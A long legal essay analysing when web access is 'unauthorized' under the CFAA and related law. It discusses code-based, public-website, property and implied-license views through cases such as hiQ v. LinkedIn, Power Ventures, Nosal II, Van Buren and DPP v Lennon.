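The judge concluded that hiQ's scraping had breached the agreement, but he did not grant LinkedIn judgment on it because a jury could find that LinkedIn had given up its right to enforce the rule, or had led hiQ to believe that it didn't mind. Some LinkedIn employees may have known about the scraping as early as October 2014, and others had attended hiQ's conferences and accepted awards there. He granted judgment only on hiQ's use of fake accounts. hiQ had hired contractors to log in to LinkedIn and check the identities of its customers' employees, and when LinkedIn restricted their accounts, hiQ told them to create fake ones. *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports only that he granted LinkedIn's motion on the contract claim, which makes the ruling sound broader than it was.

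The point he left for a jury bears on consent more generally, because an owner who knows about a visitor's conduct and does nothing for years may lose the right to object, even if its written terms forbid the conduct. That defense depends on how the owner behaved after learning of the conduct, so an owner who has never noticed the visitor has not acquiesced.

The case settled before reaching a jury. On December 6, 2022, the companies filed hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), and the court approved it two days later, as Neuburger (2022) notes in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated access to LinkedIn without written permission, "whether logged in" or not, and on using fake accounts. It also had to delete its scraping and analysis software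 and all the profile data it had collected.

hiQ also conceded that LinkedIn had suffered the $5,000 loss that a civil CFAA suit requires, and that LinkedIn "may establish" liability under the Act for its data collection and its use of fake accounts to open password-protected pages. It accepted liability for trespass to chattels as well. As ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out, the CFAA concessions do not serve as precedent, because the parties agreed to them. They are not good evidence of what the law is either. In March 2020 hiQ's chief executive had put its debts at $895,000, and it had been dormant since 2019, so it had little reason to keep fighting.

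So hiQ's scraping of public profiles was probably not a federal crime. It did breach hiQ's contract with LinkedIn, although LinkedIn may have lost the right to enforce the terms against scraping. After May 2017, nobody at hiQ could have believed that LinkedIn agreed to the scraping.

Contract law may not help a website owner against a visitor who has never opened an account. Berzon noted that LinkedIn had not explained how it could still enforce its User Agreement against hiQ after ending hiQ's status as a user. In 2024, in *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data*, the trial court for the Northern District of California allowed "logged-off" scraping. Pattison and colleagues discuss the decision as a ruling on terms of service. A company that collects only what it can see without logging in is therefore in a stronger position than hiQ, which had bought LinkedIn subscriptions and whose contractors had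 used fake accounts.

### IP-address blocks

An owner who wants to keep a page public but exclude one visitor can block that visitor's IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. Before *hiQ*, a federal judge in California had treated such a block, combined with a letter, as enough to make access unauthorized.

3taps copied listings from the classified-ads site craigslist and supplied them to other businesses. According to the digital rights group EFF, one of these, Padmapper, showed apartment listings on a map, which craigslist did not do at the time. Craigslist sent 3taps a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses, but 3taps got around the block and kept copying. In *Craigslist Inc. v. 3taps Inc* (2013), Judge Charles Breyer refused to dismiss craigslist's CFAA claim. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, he accepted that craigslist had authorized everyone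 by putting up a public website, but held that it could revoke this permission "on a case-by-case basis". Project DISCO quotes him as noting that Congress understood the difference between public and nonpublic information and had not written it into (a)(2).

Both cases involved a public site, a letter to one company and technical measures against it. Their outcomes differ mainly because the judges describe an open page differently. Breyer treated craigslist as having given the whole world permission, which the giver can usually withdraw. Berzon reasoned that nobody needed LinkedIn's permission in the first place, so LinkedIn had nothing to withdraw. The view that a public website "authorizes everyone" therefore lets the owner exclude visitors, though it may seem the more generous account of their rights.

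Breyer's account seems closer to what an owner does when it sets up a public website. Berzon's gives visitors clearer limits on criminal liability, and trial courts in the Ninth Circuit are likely to give it more weight because her decision is later and comes from the appeals court. Neither ruling was final, though, and Breyer was deciding only whether craigslist's claim could go forward.

Techdirt's *Unfortunate Ruling Says Changing Your IP Address Can Be 'Unauthorized Access'* argues that craigslist's IP block did not matter. Most people use several IP addresses in a day, often without thinking about it, so a block delays a visitor for a few seconds and does not really keep anyone out. The article also criticizes Breyer for apparently confusing unauthorized access with the separate requirement of intent. A block and a letter help to show that 3taps *knew* craigslist wanted it gone, but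 they do not by themselves show that its access was unauthorized.

The code-based view and the public-website view can lead to different conclusions about IP blocks. Someone who thinks only technical barriers count could decide that an IP block is a barrier, though a weak one, and that getting around it is an offense. On Berzon's reasoning, blocking one visitor from a public page does not mean that people generally need permission to visit it.

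LinkedIn also had anti-scraping systems aimed at all scrapers, not only hiQ. The evidence before Judge Chen in 2022 showed that hiQ had been trying to get around them since May 2014 by imitating human visitors and buying access to collections of IP addresses. Anyone with a web browser could view the profiles, but the evidence also showed that in early 2017 the systems at times stopped 99% or more of hiQ's requests.

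The Ninth Circuit's test is whether someone circumvents a computer's "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions", such as password requirements. A system that blocks all scrapers is probably not such a rule, because it limits how people may collect the pages, not who may see them, though a later court might decide otherwise. Berzon describes the case as one where the owner refuses access to "a particular person—or bot", which treats blocking a bot like banning a person.

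### CAPTCHAs and robots.txt

A CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, is a harder case. It resembles a password prompt because every visitor may have to pass it before the page appears. But it does not check *who* the visitor is, and the owner is willing to let any person read the page. The Ninth Circuit did not discuss CAPTCHAs in *hiQ*. Its reasoning suggests that a page behind one is still public, because the court was concerned with information that an owner has marked as private. A judge who emphasized the phrase "generally applicable rules" could reasonably disagree, especially if a program had solved the test by pretending to be a person.

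AI agents make this question more pressing because many of them work through a user's own browser. Pattison and colleagues, who argue for wider access for agents acting on a user's behalf, describe an arms race in which websites block agents with tools such as Turnstile, a free product from the internet company Cloudflare, and developers soon find ways around them. If getting past such a tool counted as unauthorized access, an agent could commit an offense by opening a page that its user was free to read.

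A robots.txt file is much less like a gate. As Berzon notes, bots comply with it voluntarily, although a site may block a bot that ignores it. LinkedIn's file barred hiQ's bots, but she still put the profiles in the first group. On this view, ignoring robots.txt does not make access to a public page unauthorized. The file is still good evidence of what the owner wants, so the operator of a bot that ignores it can't claim that the owner consented, even though the access may be legal.

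Robots.txt has depended on custom more than on law. Pattison and colleagues report that robots.txt and bot-detection tools effectively regulated automated access before 2024, and that most scrapers still respect robots.txt. It is less clear whether AI agents do. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents, which found explicit statements that crawlers respect robots.txt for only 6 agents and no clear statement for 16. Kadaboina takes this as evidence that agents are not honoring even basic requests to stay out. But the survey counted statements, and a developer's statement, or lack of one, may not reflect what its crawler does.

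### The public-website view on the five cases

Nobody needs permission to open the shop's public product page. If the shop warns one visitor to stay away, that visitor no longer has its agreement, but the page is still open to everyone else, so on Berzon's reasoning the visitor probably still does not violate the CFAA by opening it. Breyer's reasoning in *3Taps* supports the opposite conclusion, at least if the shop has also blocked the visitor's IP address, and so does the Justice Department's policy on unambiguous cease-and-desist letters.

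The changed number is harder to classify. If the other customer's record opens without a login for anyone who types the address, it is open to the general public. But the other customer never chose to make it public, as LinkedIn's members had done with their profiles. Berzon's test is whether access requires permission, which suggests that the record belongs in the first group. Her reliance on what people meant to make public suggests the opposite. If customers have to log in before they can see any record, the site is not public, and the question is whether one customer's permission extends to other customers' records.

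This view helps little with the login that also opens an unrelated folder. People plainly need permission to use the organization's system, and the user has permission to enter it. The case falls in the second group if that permission covers the folder and in the third if it doesn't, but sorting computers into groups cannot settle what the permission covers.

The other system in the password case also requires permission. Even with a working password, the agent's access is unauthorized unless someone entitled to share the account meant the agent to use it. Berzon cites *Nosal II*, an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against a former employee who used current employees' logins to collect confidential information from his old company's computers. The court held that he had acted without authorization, even though the logins worked.

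## The view that the owner's stated wishes decide

The logins in *Nosal II* worked, but the company that owned the computers had withdrawn its permission. For anyone who thinks of a computer as property, that withdrawal made the access unauthorized. On this view, the owner may decide who uses the computer and for what, whether or not there is a technical barrier, just as a guest must leave when the host asks, even if the door is unlocked.

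Three of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices reasoned this way, dissenting in *Van Buren*. The majority rejected only part of their position.

### Justice Thomas's dissent

Justice Thomas, who wrote for the three, starts with the example of a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. He reads the CFAA as punishing people who use someone else's computer in ways that go beyond the owner's consent.

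Thomas's textual argument depends on the word "entitled". He argues that a person is entitled to do something only when the proper grounds for it exist. An employee may pull the fire alarm if there is a fire, but not to delay a meeting he hasn't prepared for. Van Buren could look up license plates only for police work, and this search was not police work, so he was not entitled to the record. Thomas accuses the majority of treating a person who may obtain information in one circumstance as if he may obtain it in every circumstance.

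Some results of the majority's reading are strange, because so much depends on whether a ban has an exception. If a credit-card company forbids an employee to look up customers' purchases and he looks up his ex-wife's, he has violated the Act. But if the company lets him look up purchases when an account shows signs of fraud, looking up his ex-wife's does not violate it. Similarly, a scientist who may open atomic weapons blueprints for some legitimate purpose would not exceed authorized access by taking them for an unfriendly country, though he would presumably be breaking other laws.

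Thomas also relies on trespass law, using an illustration from the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. A landowner lets his neighbor draw water from a spring for the neighbor's own use, but refuses to let another man do so. At that man's urging, the neighbor enters and fetches water for him. The neighbor has trespassed, even though the path was open to him and he was allowed to use the spring for himself.

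Thomas accepts that authorization under the Act depends on whether the gates are up or down, but he thinks their position can change with the circumstances. In one of his examples, an employer tells an employee not to log in to her work laptop while she is in a country with untrustworthy networks. If she logs in anyway, she does so without authorization, even though her password works and she only wants to check her email. Of his examples, this one bears most directly on unguarded paths because it does not depend on a bad motive.

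The majority answered that courts should import common-law rules into a statute only when Congress uses a common-law term, not when it writes an offense that merely resembles a common-law offense. It also considered property law a poor guide because Congress wrote the Act partly to fill gaps in that law. Thomas replied that Congress could fill those gaps by dropping the requirements of a physical entry or a loss while keeping the rule that permission has limits.

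Thomas seems right about the history, but the majority has a better argument from the statute's structure. If a bad purpose always cancels permission, an employee who logs on to get a file for personal reasons is "without authorization" from the start, and the words "exceeds authorized access" cover few additional cases. Thomas replied with the example of an officer who logs in properly at the start of a shift and sells searches hours later. The phrase would still cover cases like that, but not many others.

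Even so, footnote 8 leaves room for an owner to shut someone out entirely by words alone.

### Power Ventures and the need for two permissions

The main precedent on that point is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Power Ventures* after the company Vachani ran. The company's website, Power.com, let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it promised $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. When a user clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on the user's Facebook profile, and the user's friends often then got a message or an email. More than 60,000 emails went out through Facebook's system.

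Facebook found out on December 1 and sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It wanted Power to join Facebook Connect, its program for outside developers, and accept the program's terms. Power resisted. Facebook blocked Power's IP address, and Power switched to other addresses. The campaign continued until late January 2009, by which time Facebook had sued.

Judge Susan Graber wrote that Power had at least arguable permission before the letter. Users who clicked the button had done something like letting a friend log in to their email, and Power could reasonably have thought that this was enough. After the letter, Power was acting without authorization and knew it. It admitted in the lawsuit that it had used Facebook's data without Facebook's permission, and its chief executive had written soon after the letter that the company should prepare to turn a block into "a national battle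 that gets us huge attention".

Graber explained why the users' consent no longer sufficed by comparing Facebook to a bank. In her example, a customer lends a friend the key to her safe deposit box so that he can borrow her jewelry. When he arrives carrying a shotgun, the bank throws him out and bans him. Having the key does not entitle him to return, because he needs permission from both the customer, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the building. Power likewise needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

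The shotgun makes the example more persuasive than it should be. Any bank would throw out an armed man, but Facebook objected that Power had not signed up for its program. A closer comparison is a bank that bans a customer's friend because he works for a rival bank. Many readers would find that ban less appealing, though the bank might still have the right to impose it. The rule in *Power Ventures* does not require the owner to have a good reason.

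Power Ventures' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017) argued that only the users' authorization counted, because they owned the photos and contacts they kept in Facebook, a "digital scrapbook." Power said that if Facebook objected, it could have asked the users to withdraw their consent or closed their accounts. Power also thought it made no sense for the users' consent to count as authorization one day and not the next. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

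Graber answers that last complaint by also writing that Power initially had *implied* permission from Facebook. If so, Power had permission from both Facebook and the users before the letter, and only from the users after it. The argument about ownership is harder to dismiss, since the users had more at stake in their own photos than Facebook did, but it proves less than Power needed. Owning jewelry kept in a bank does not give anyone a say over who enters the bank, and a user's consent could hardly cover data that belonged to the user's friends.

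Critics of *Power Ventures* sometimes overlook its limits. Graber held that breaking a website's terms of use cannot by itself violate the CFAA. Getting around an IP block is not enough by itself either, because a blocked visitor may not know about the block, or may think a roommate caused it. Berzon later distinguished the case in *hiQ* because Facebook's data was behind a login. So in the Ninth Circuit, a letter can probably revoke permission only where access requires permission.

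McCarthy, in *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, doubts whether *Power Ventures* is still good law in the Ninth Circuit after some recent decisions. A trial judge did rely on it in a March 2026 order against Perplexity's AI browser, but the appeals court vacated the order that August because it thought the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*.

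### Revoked credentials in Nosal

*United States v. Nosal* (2016), known as *Nosal II*, applies the same idea to a workplace. David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry to start a competitor, and the firm revoked his credentials. Former colleagues working with him, who had also lost their access, then got into the firm's database with the password of his former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to share it. Two of the three judges held that someone whose access the owner has clearly revoked cannot lawfully get back in by borrowing a current employee's login.

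Judge Reinhardt dissented because he thought the holder of a valid account could also give permission. He feared the Act would otherwise cover ordinary password sharing, such as asking a spouse to log in to a bank's website and pay a bill when the bank forbids it. The majority replied that its case was about former employees whose access the company had revoked, not about password sharing in general.

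This distinction helps reconcile *Nosal II* with *Durenleau*, the Third Circuit's 2025 decision. In both cases a current employee willingly shared her password. The employee in *Durenleau* did so, according to Sidley, because a state licensing problem could not wait. Her employer had not revoked her access or that of the woman who received the password. Anyone who holds the property view consistently should find *Durenleau* hard to accept, because the employer had stated its wishes in its computer-use policies. The revocation rule is narrower because it requires the owner to have told a particular person that their access is over.

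### When the owner has said nothing

How an owner ends permission is a separate question from whether a visitor has any before the owner speaks. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether anyone may access a site like Facebook until its owner says otherwise. It did not have to decide because the users had given Power permission at the start.

The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, came closer to an answer in *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer* (2003). EF sold student tours and listed its prices on a public website. A rival called Explorica hired Zefer to write a program that copied the prices so that Explorica could undercut them. The trial court had asked whether this went against EF's "reasonable expectations". The appeals court rejected that test, since an owner who wants to ban scrapers can easily say so on its site, and visitors should not have to guess.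 It did accept that a ban can be implicit, as when a site asks for a password. (Zefer was still bound by an injunction, because it could not help Explorica do what a court had already forbidden Explorica to do.)

On this approach, a visitor to a public page has weak permission until the owner states a restriction. The restriction then counts even if no technical control enforces it. That part of the rule now depends on whether a stated restriction can count as a gate, and it conflicts with *hiQ*, at least for a page that anyone can open.

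For property generally, the natural default is to treat an owner's silence as refusal. Nobody may drive off in a stranger's car just because its owner never said not to. Applied to the web, however, that default would make almost everyone who follows a link a trespasser. Thomas does not go that far. His examples begin with an owner who has granted something within limits, or an employer who has given an instruction. He also suggests that the Act might not cover a person who believes he may use a computer in some way because such use is "common and tolerated". That is sensible, but it means that when the owner has said nothing, permission depends on custom rather than on the owner's stated wishes.

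Requiring a *stated* wish also weakens one of the property view's advantages over the code-based view. Jennifer, who browses patient files over the hospital's open network, seems an obvious trespasser if computers are property. But if the hospital never put up a notice or wrote to her, she might not be liable under a rule like the one in *Zefer* unless a court found the ban implicit in the nature of the files. Inferring a ban from what the owner would obviously want is close to the "reasonable expectations" test that the First Circuit rejected.

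### Contract and trespass to chattels

An owner's words have a clearer legal effect outside the CFAA. Someone who accepts a website's terms and breaks them can owe damages, even if the site had no barrier. hiQ fared worse under contract law than under the CFAA. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and Graber noted that Power did not appear to have a contract with Facebook to breach.

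Although trespass to chattels requires no agreement, it is a weak basis for the property view in California because *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) requires injury. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. He continued after Intel told him to stop and tried to block him. Intel lost by four votes to three because it objected to the emails' content and the time its employees spent on them, neither of which was an injury to its computers.

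The decision exposes a problem with Thomas's use of the spring. A person who walks across someone's land without permission commits a trespass even if he harms nothing. But the common law gives the owner of movable property, such as a server, no claim for a harmless touch, on the theory that the owner's right to protect it with reasonable force is enough. If courts applied the common law faithfully to computers, an owner who objected to a harmless visitor would mostly have to rely on blocking him, which is close to what Kerr recommends.

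Thomas could reply that his valet example and his bailment cases (in which someone holds another person's goods for a limited purpose) concern movable property, and that Congress wrote the CFAA because the old torts and crimes required proof of too much. That is a fair reply, but the property view would then depend on an argument about what Congress added to the common law, rather than simply applying the common law.

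### Ryanair and the $5,000 loss

A company can persuade a court that its letter revoked permission and still lose its CFAA suit. Ryanair sued Booking.com in 2020 over the scraping of its website, and pointed to the cease-and-desist letters it had sent. Ryanair said it had also built a program, Shield, to block unauthorized scrapers, and that the defendants got around it. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025), the federal trial court in Delaware took the view that after such a letter the CFAA forbids access even to information available to anyone who opens a free account.

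That extends *Power Ventures* to a login that keeps almost nobody out, since a visitor only has to register. It was the letter that excluded Booking.com. JD Supra's *District Court Ruling Offers Insight* concludes that pages open to everyone are unlikely to get much protection under the Act, but that a notice letter can revoke access to areas behind an account. An owner who wants to be able to exclude people by letter therefore has a reason to add a sign-up form.

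The court threw out Ryanair's claim under § 1030(a)(2) before trial. As McCarthy explains, Booking.com had obtained only information that its own customers had entered. Other claims went to a jury in July 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Booking.com Wins Reversal of Verdict for Ryanair Scraping Case* (2025) reports that the jurors found Booking.com had knowingly defrauded Ryanair. They put the loss at exactly $5,000, the statutory minimum. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, calls the figure meaningless and blames a confusing jury instruction.

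In January 2025 Judge William Bryson overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved "at least $5,000 of loss attributable to Booking.com" (quoted in Irish Legal News, *Judge overturns Ryanair's US court win against Booking.com*). Having to attribute the loss could be a problem for other plaintiffs, since a company that defends its site against scrapers in general may struggle to show how much any one of them cost it. Facebook did not have this problem, because nobody disputed that its employees had spent more than $5,000 worth of time investigating Power.

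Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit, where Booking.com argues that it never violated the Act. The appeal appears to be undecided. The same court decided *Durenleau*, but that case concerned current employees and is little guide to how the court will treat a competitor that ignored a letter.

### Whether a letter should be able to create a crime

Kerr's main objection to enforcing owners' rules through the CFAA was that website owners could then define crimes in terms of service that nobody reads. Defenders of the property view can respond by relying on cease-and-desist letters instead of terms of service, leaving lesser breaches to contract and tort law. Someone who receives such a letter knows that the owner wants them gone, so they mostly avoid the problem of people committing crimes by accident. This is roughly the position in *Power Ventures*, where Graber contrasted an individual letter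 with the "permission skirmishes" that ordinary users may face.

This distinction could be hard to maintain. Graber left open what happens when a site's terms automatically end permission for any user who breaks them. If courts enforced such a clause, the terms would again define crimes, because breaking them would end permission and further use would then be criminal. Courts should probably refuse to enforce it, because a user who never read the terms wouldn't know that permission had ended.

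Clear notice also leaves the owner with the power to choose who becomes a criminal. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warns that companies could use letters to criminalize routine data journalism, including scraping and the use of test accounts. A journalist would understand such a letter, but the committee worries that the company she is investigating could send it.

A defender can point out that trespass law already gives owners this power. A shopkeeper who bans a customer can often have him arrested if he returns, whatever the reason for the ban. Thomas adds that federal law punishes letting a horse eat grass on federal land about as harshly as an ordinary violation of the Act. The shopkeeper comparison is a good one, but the existence of other sweeping criminal laws, such as the one on grazing, is no reason to read an unclear law broadly.

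The appeal to civil remedies can also be used against the property view. In *Catching Up on Ninth Circuit CFAA Jurisprudence*, Goldman asks why Nosal's case needed criminal law if trade secret law already protected his former employer. If contract and tort are adequate for people who ignore terms of service, they may also be adequate for many people who ignore an owner's letter. The case for giving the letter legal effect is strongest where those remedies are unavailable, as with a stranger who has no contract with the owner, does no damage to the computer, and keeps coming back for other people's private data.

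### The property view on the five cases

The shop's product page is an easy case. The shop published the price on an open page, which shows that it wants people to read it, so the visitor may do so.

Once the shop has warned this visitor to stay away, any further visit is unauthorized on the property view, even though the page still opens. *Zefer* supports this result and *hiQ* opposes it. The shop would still gain little from a civil suit, since one more page view does not harm its server and is very unlikely to cost it $5,000.

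The case of the changed number depends largely on whether unstated limits count. The shop let the customer in to see her own record, and Thomas would probably conclude that she was never entitled to see anyone else's. Under *Zefer*, she could answer that the shop neither told her to keep out of the other records nor protected them with a password. In the Ninth Circuit, a line in the terms of service would not be enough to make her access unauthorized.

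The login that opens too much resembles the valet's key. The organization issued the login for one job, and opening the unrelated folder is outside that job even though the login allows it. But after *Van Buren*, the organization would need something closer to a flat ban on opening the folder to have a CFAA claim. If it has never mentioned the folder, its stated wishes do not decide the case.

The agent that finds a password needs permission from two parties if the account belongs to the principal and the system belongs to someone else. The principal may be willing to lend the account, as Power's users were, and that might be enough until the system's owner objects. But Power's users clicked a button to agree, whereas this principal only handed over a file that happened to contain a password. Under *Nosal II*, a working password borrowed from somebody else does not restore the principal's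 access once the system's owner has revoked it.

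## The view that custom decides, through implied license

Most owners never say who may use their property, but visitors usually know anyway. On a weekday afternoon, a stranger may open the unlocked door of a flower shop and look around, but may not do the same at an unlocked house. People know the difference without being told because they have spent their lives around shops and houses.

In law, an implied license is permission inferred from custom and conduct instead of words. It covers the case that the property view handles worst, when the owner has said nothing. On this view, whether an unguarded path amounts to permission depends on what people generally take that kind of path to mean.

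### The front porch

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) explains how such a license works. Police had an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. Two detectives took a drug-sniffing dog to his front door, the dog signaled that it smelled drugs, and the police used that signal to get a warrant. The Court had to decide whether taking the dog to the door was itself a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

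In Florida v. Jardines, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that bringing a drug-sniffing dog onto a porch to investigate the home was a search. Justice Scalia wrote that people treat a knocker on a front door as permission for all sorts of visitors, including peddlers, to walk up the path, knock, wait briefly and leave. A police officer may do the same. But custom doesn't permit anyone to explore the porch with a trained dog, because a license covers only a particular area and a specific purpose. Justice Kagan, concurring, compared the detectives to a stranger who stands on the porch, as any visitor may, but looks through the windows with powerful binoculars, which visitors don't do.

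Justice Alito, dissenting, agreed that custom creates the license and limits it. Visitors must keep to the usual path, stay away in the middle of the night and not linger. The detective and his leashed dog had kept to the path and left within a minute or two, and Alito noted that the majority could not cite any case from a common-law country holding that this was a trespass.

Scalia thought the terms of the license so plain that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters follow them without legal knowledge. He was right about Girl Scouts, but the justices split five to four over what the license allowed on a front porch, even though porches are familiar places. Custom therefore seems to give clear answers mainly about conduct that is already common.

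### Kerr's theory of trespass norms

In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), Kerr applies this way of thinking to computers. He first notes that ordinary trespass statutes are hardly clearer than the CFAA. New York punishes people who enter premises "unlawfully", which it defines as entering when not "licensed or privileged" to do so. The results would baffle someone unfamiliar with human social life, but people can live with such an empty definition because of what Kerr calls trespass norms, which are broadly shared attitudes about what counts as an uninvited entry into someone's private space.

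Some of these norms are about the kind of space. A home is closed by default, and a shop is open during business hours. Others are about the way in. An open window at the flower shop is not an invitation to climb in, since everyone understands that windows are there to let in light. Still others are about who is entering. Someone who finds a house key on the street can open the door but has no permission to, because the owner did not give him the key.

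Kerr then argues that the norm of the web is openness. By default, a web server answers anyone who sends it a correctly addressed request, without checking who is asking. He compares someone who puts a server online to a seller at a public fair, who has agreed to let everybody see the goods. A part of the web is closed if its owner requires authentication, such as a password.

Kerr calls anything less a mere "speed bump." He includes unpublished addresses, terms of use, IP blocks and limits based on cookies, which are small pieces of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser. The *New York Times* used a cookie to count the stories a reader had opened and asked for a subscription after ten in a month. Readers could erase the cookie and start again, and Kerr thinks doing so was not trespass.

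### Where custom and code part ways

This is close to the code-based view Kerr defended in 2003, but the reason is different. A password prompt now matters mainly because of what people understand by it, and only secondarily because it is code. Kerr admits that his earlier test, whether someone had circumvented a restriction in the code, was vague.

The two tests give different results for code that blocks people without identifying them, such as an IP block or a CAPTCHA. Under the 2003 test, getting around either could count as circumvention. Under the 2016 test it does not, though Kerr calls the CAPTCHA a close case. He reaches that result because a CAPTCHA shows every visitor the characters it asks them to type.

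They can also disagree about credentials that still work. Robert Steele, a backup system administrator, set up a backdoor account for his job and kept using it after he resigned. The company had taken back his laptop and had him sign a letter promising to stay off its network, but it had never changed the password. The Fourth Circuit held that his access was unauthorized, and Kerr agrees, because an owner who issues an account can also withdraw it. Kerr's theory therefore gives the owner's words some force, but only where a login is required. A strict code-based view has trouble explaining the result, since nothing technical stopped Steele.

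Kerr draws his clearest distinction between two kinds of long number. Many sites store the first kind in a user's browser after login so that the user need not log in again, and anyone who steals it can get into the account. The second kind is hard to guess and appears at the end of the addresses of some unpublished web pages. In both cases the outsider only sends the right number to a server. Kerr would treat using the stolen login number as trespass and guessing the address as lawful, and he accepts that the difference is "a matter of social understanding rather than technology". If he is right, nobody can tell what counts as a gate by examining the software alone.

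### The Internet worm

Courts had inferred permission, and its limits, from shared understandings long before Kerr's article. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the first federal appeals decision on authorization under the CFAA, is an early example. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to expose weak security without disrupting anything, but it spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Dealing with it cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

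The worm got into some computers by guessing passwords and into others through bugs in a mail program and in a program that gave out information about users. Morris argued that he was allowed to use both programs, so at most he had exceeded his authorized access, which the provision he was charged under did not cover. The Second Circuit disagreed because he had not sent mail or looked anyone up, and so had not used the programs "in any way related to their intended function".

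Kerr compares exploiting a bug to entering a shop by the window. Software will carry out bugs and features alike, so we can tell them apart only by understanding what the program is for. The test works well for Morris, since nobody thinks that mail programs exist to let strangers run code. It is less helpful when a program does what it is for, such as returning a page, and the owner only wishes it hadn't returned that particular page.

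### Google's stored copies

Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, sued Google over its "cached" links, which let people open Google's stored copy of a web page. He wrote 51 works in three days, registered the copyright in each and posted them on a new website (Stanford CIS, 2006). He deliberately left out the no-archive tag, a line of code he could have used to tell Google not to offer copies. The court found that he had set out to "manufacture a claim", according to *Less Than It Seems* (Scrivener's Error, 2006).

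He lost in January 2006. In its summary, reproduced by Copycense (2006), the court held that Google had not directly infringed his copyright, that Google had an implied license to copy and distribute the works, and that his conduct barred him from claiming otherwise.

The implied license is striking because copyright law normally requires people to ask before they copy, and here the court treated the owner's silence as permission. But Field knew what Google did with pages and how to refuse, and he chose not to. The case gives much less support to inferring permission from an owner who has never heard of the tag, or who left a page open without noticing. Scrivener's Error argues that the decision means far less than it seems to. The decision also concerns permission to copy, which is separate from permission to enter a computer.

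### Five million emails

*Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), a case in the English High Court of Justice, shows that an implied license has limits. David Lennon was 16 when the insurer Domestic and General dismissed him after three months. In January 2004 he started a program that would keep sending the company emails until somebody stopped it. Most of the emails appeared to come from the company's human resources manager. The judgment estimates that about five million arrived, but elsewhere it puts the number at half a million.

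Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 with modifying the company's computers without authorization. His lawyer argued that the servers existed to receive email, so the company had consented to each message and therefore to all of them. The trial judge dismissed the charge.

The High Court reversed that decision. Mr Justice Jack accepted that anyone whose computer can receive email ordinarily consents to getting it, much as a householder consents to people walking up the path or using the letter box. But the householder does not consent to someone choking the letter box with rubbish. Jack refused to consider the emails one at a time and suggested asking what Lennon would have expected the company to say if he had asked first. The company would have let him write about his dismissal but would obviously have refused the flood of emails. Lennon later pleaded guilty and received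 a two-month curfew with an electronic tag, according to The Register's *Teen hacked e-mail server* (2006).

The two judges drew the limit in different places. Jack relied mostly on purpose, since Lennon wanted to disrupt the system. Lord Justice Keene relied on quantity and speed, and gave about as direct an answer as any court has to someone who treats an unguarded path as consent. He thought that a recipient who does not filter his mail may have consented to messages he merely doesn't want, but not to enough of them to overwhelm the server, and that an "open as opposed to a restricted configuration" does not imply such consent.

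Under *Jardines*, a peddler may walk up and knock even though many householders would tell him not to bother coming. Custom gives him permission regardless of what the particular owner would have said. Jack's question about asking first changes what an implied license is, because it makes permission depend on the owner's likely answer. That brings the test close to the property view, and to the "reasonable expectations" test that the First Circuit rejected in *Zefer*.

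American courts would also hesitate over Jack's emphasis on purpose. *Van Buren* held that a bad purpose does not take away a person's entitlement to information. A purpose limit on an implied license might still help decide whether the entitlement existed, but that would be hard to reconcile with a test that depends only on whether the gates are up or down.

### Whose custom?

Custom is hard to rely on because people disagree about what it is, as Kerr's own article illustrates. In *3Taps*, Judge Breyer thought that a person of ordinary intelligence would understand an IP block and a letter as an order to stay away. Kerr is also describing how ordinary people understand the block when he writes that Breyer is wrong, and that getting around an IP block is no worse than bending your neck to see past someone in the way.

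Kerr seems to have become less sure that the norms exist. In his 2015 draft, also titled *Norms of Computer Trespass*, he wrote that the legal lines become "surprisingly clear" once judges identify the correct norms. That year he told The Christian Science Monitor that people may access whatever the public can see without a password, because he thought most users would apply that standard. He then revised the paper substantially, as he says in *Final version, 'Norms of Computer Trespass'* on The Volokh Conspiracy. In the published version, he calls the norms "unsettled" and doubts that any widely shared ones exist yet.

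The published article also discusses a survey that raises doubts about relying on public opinion. The law professor Matthew Kugler gave 593 American adults short descriptions of computer use and asked how far each use was authorized, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The averages were all very low. Even an employee's checking the weather on a work computer averaged only 2.32, compared with 1.43 for an employee's selling trade secrets. Yet 60% thought checking the weather deserved no punishment, and another 32% would have treated it like a parking violation.

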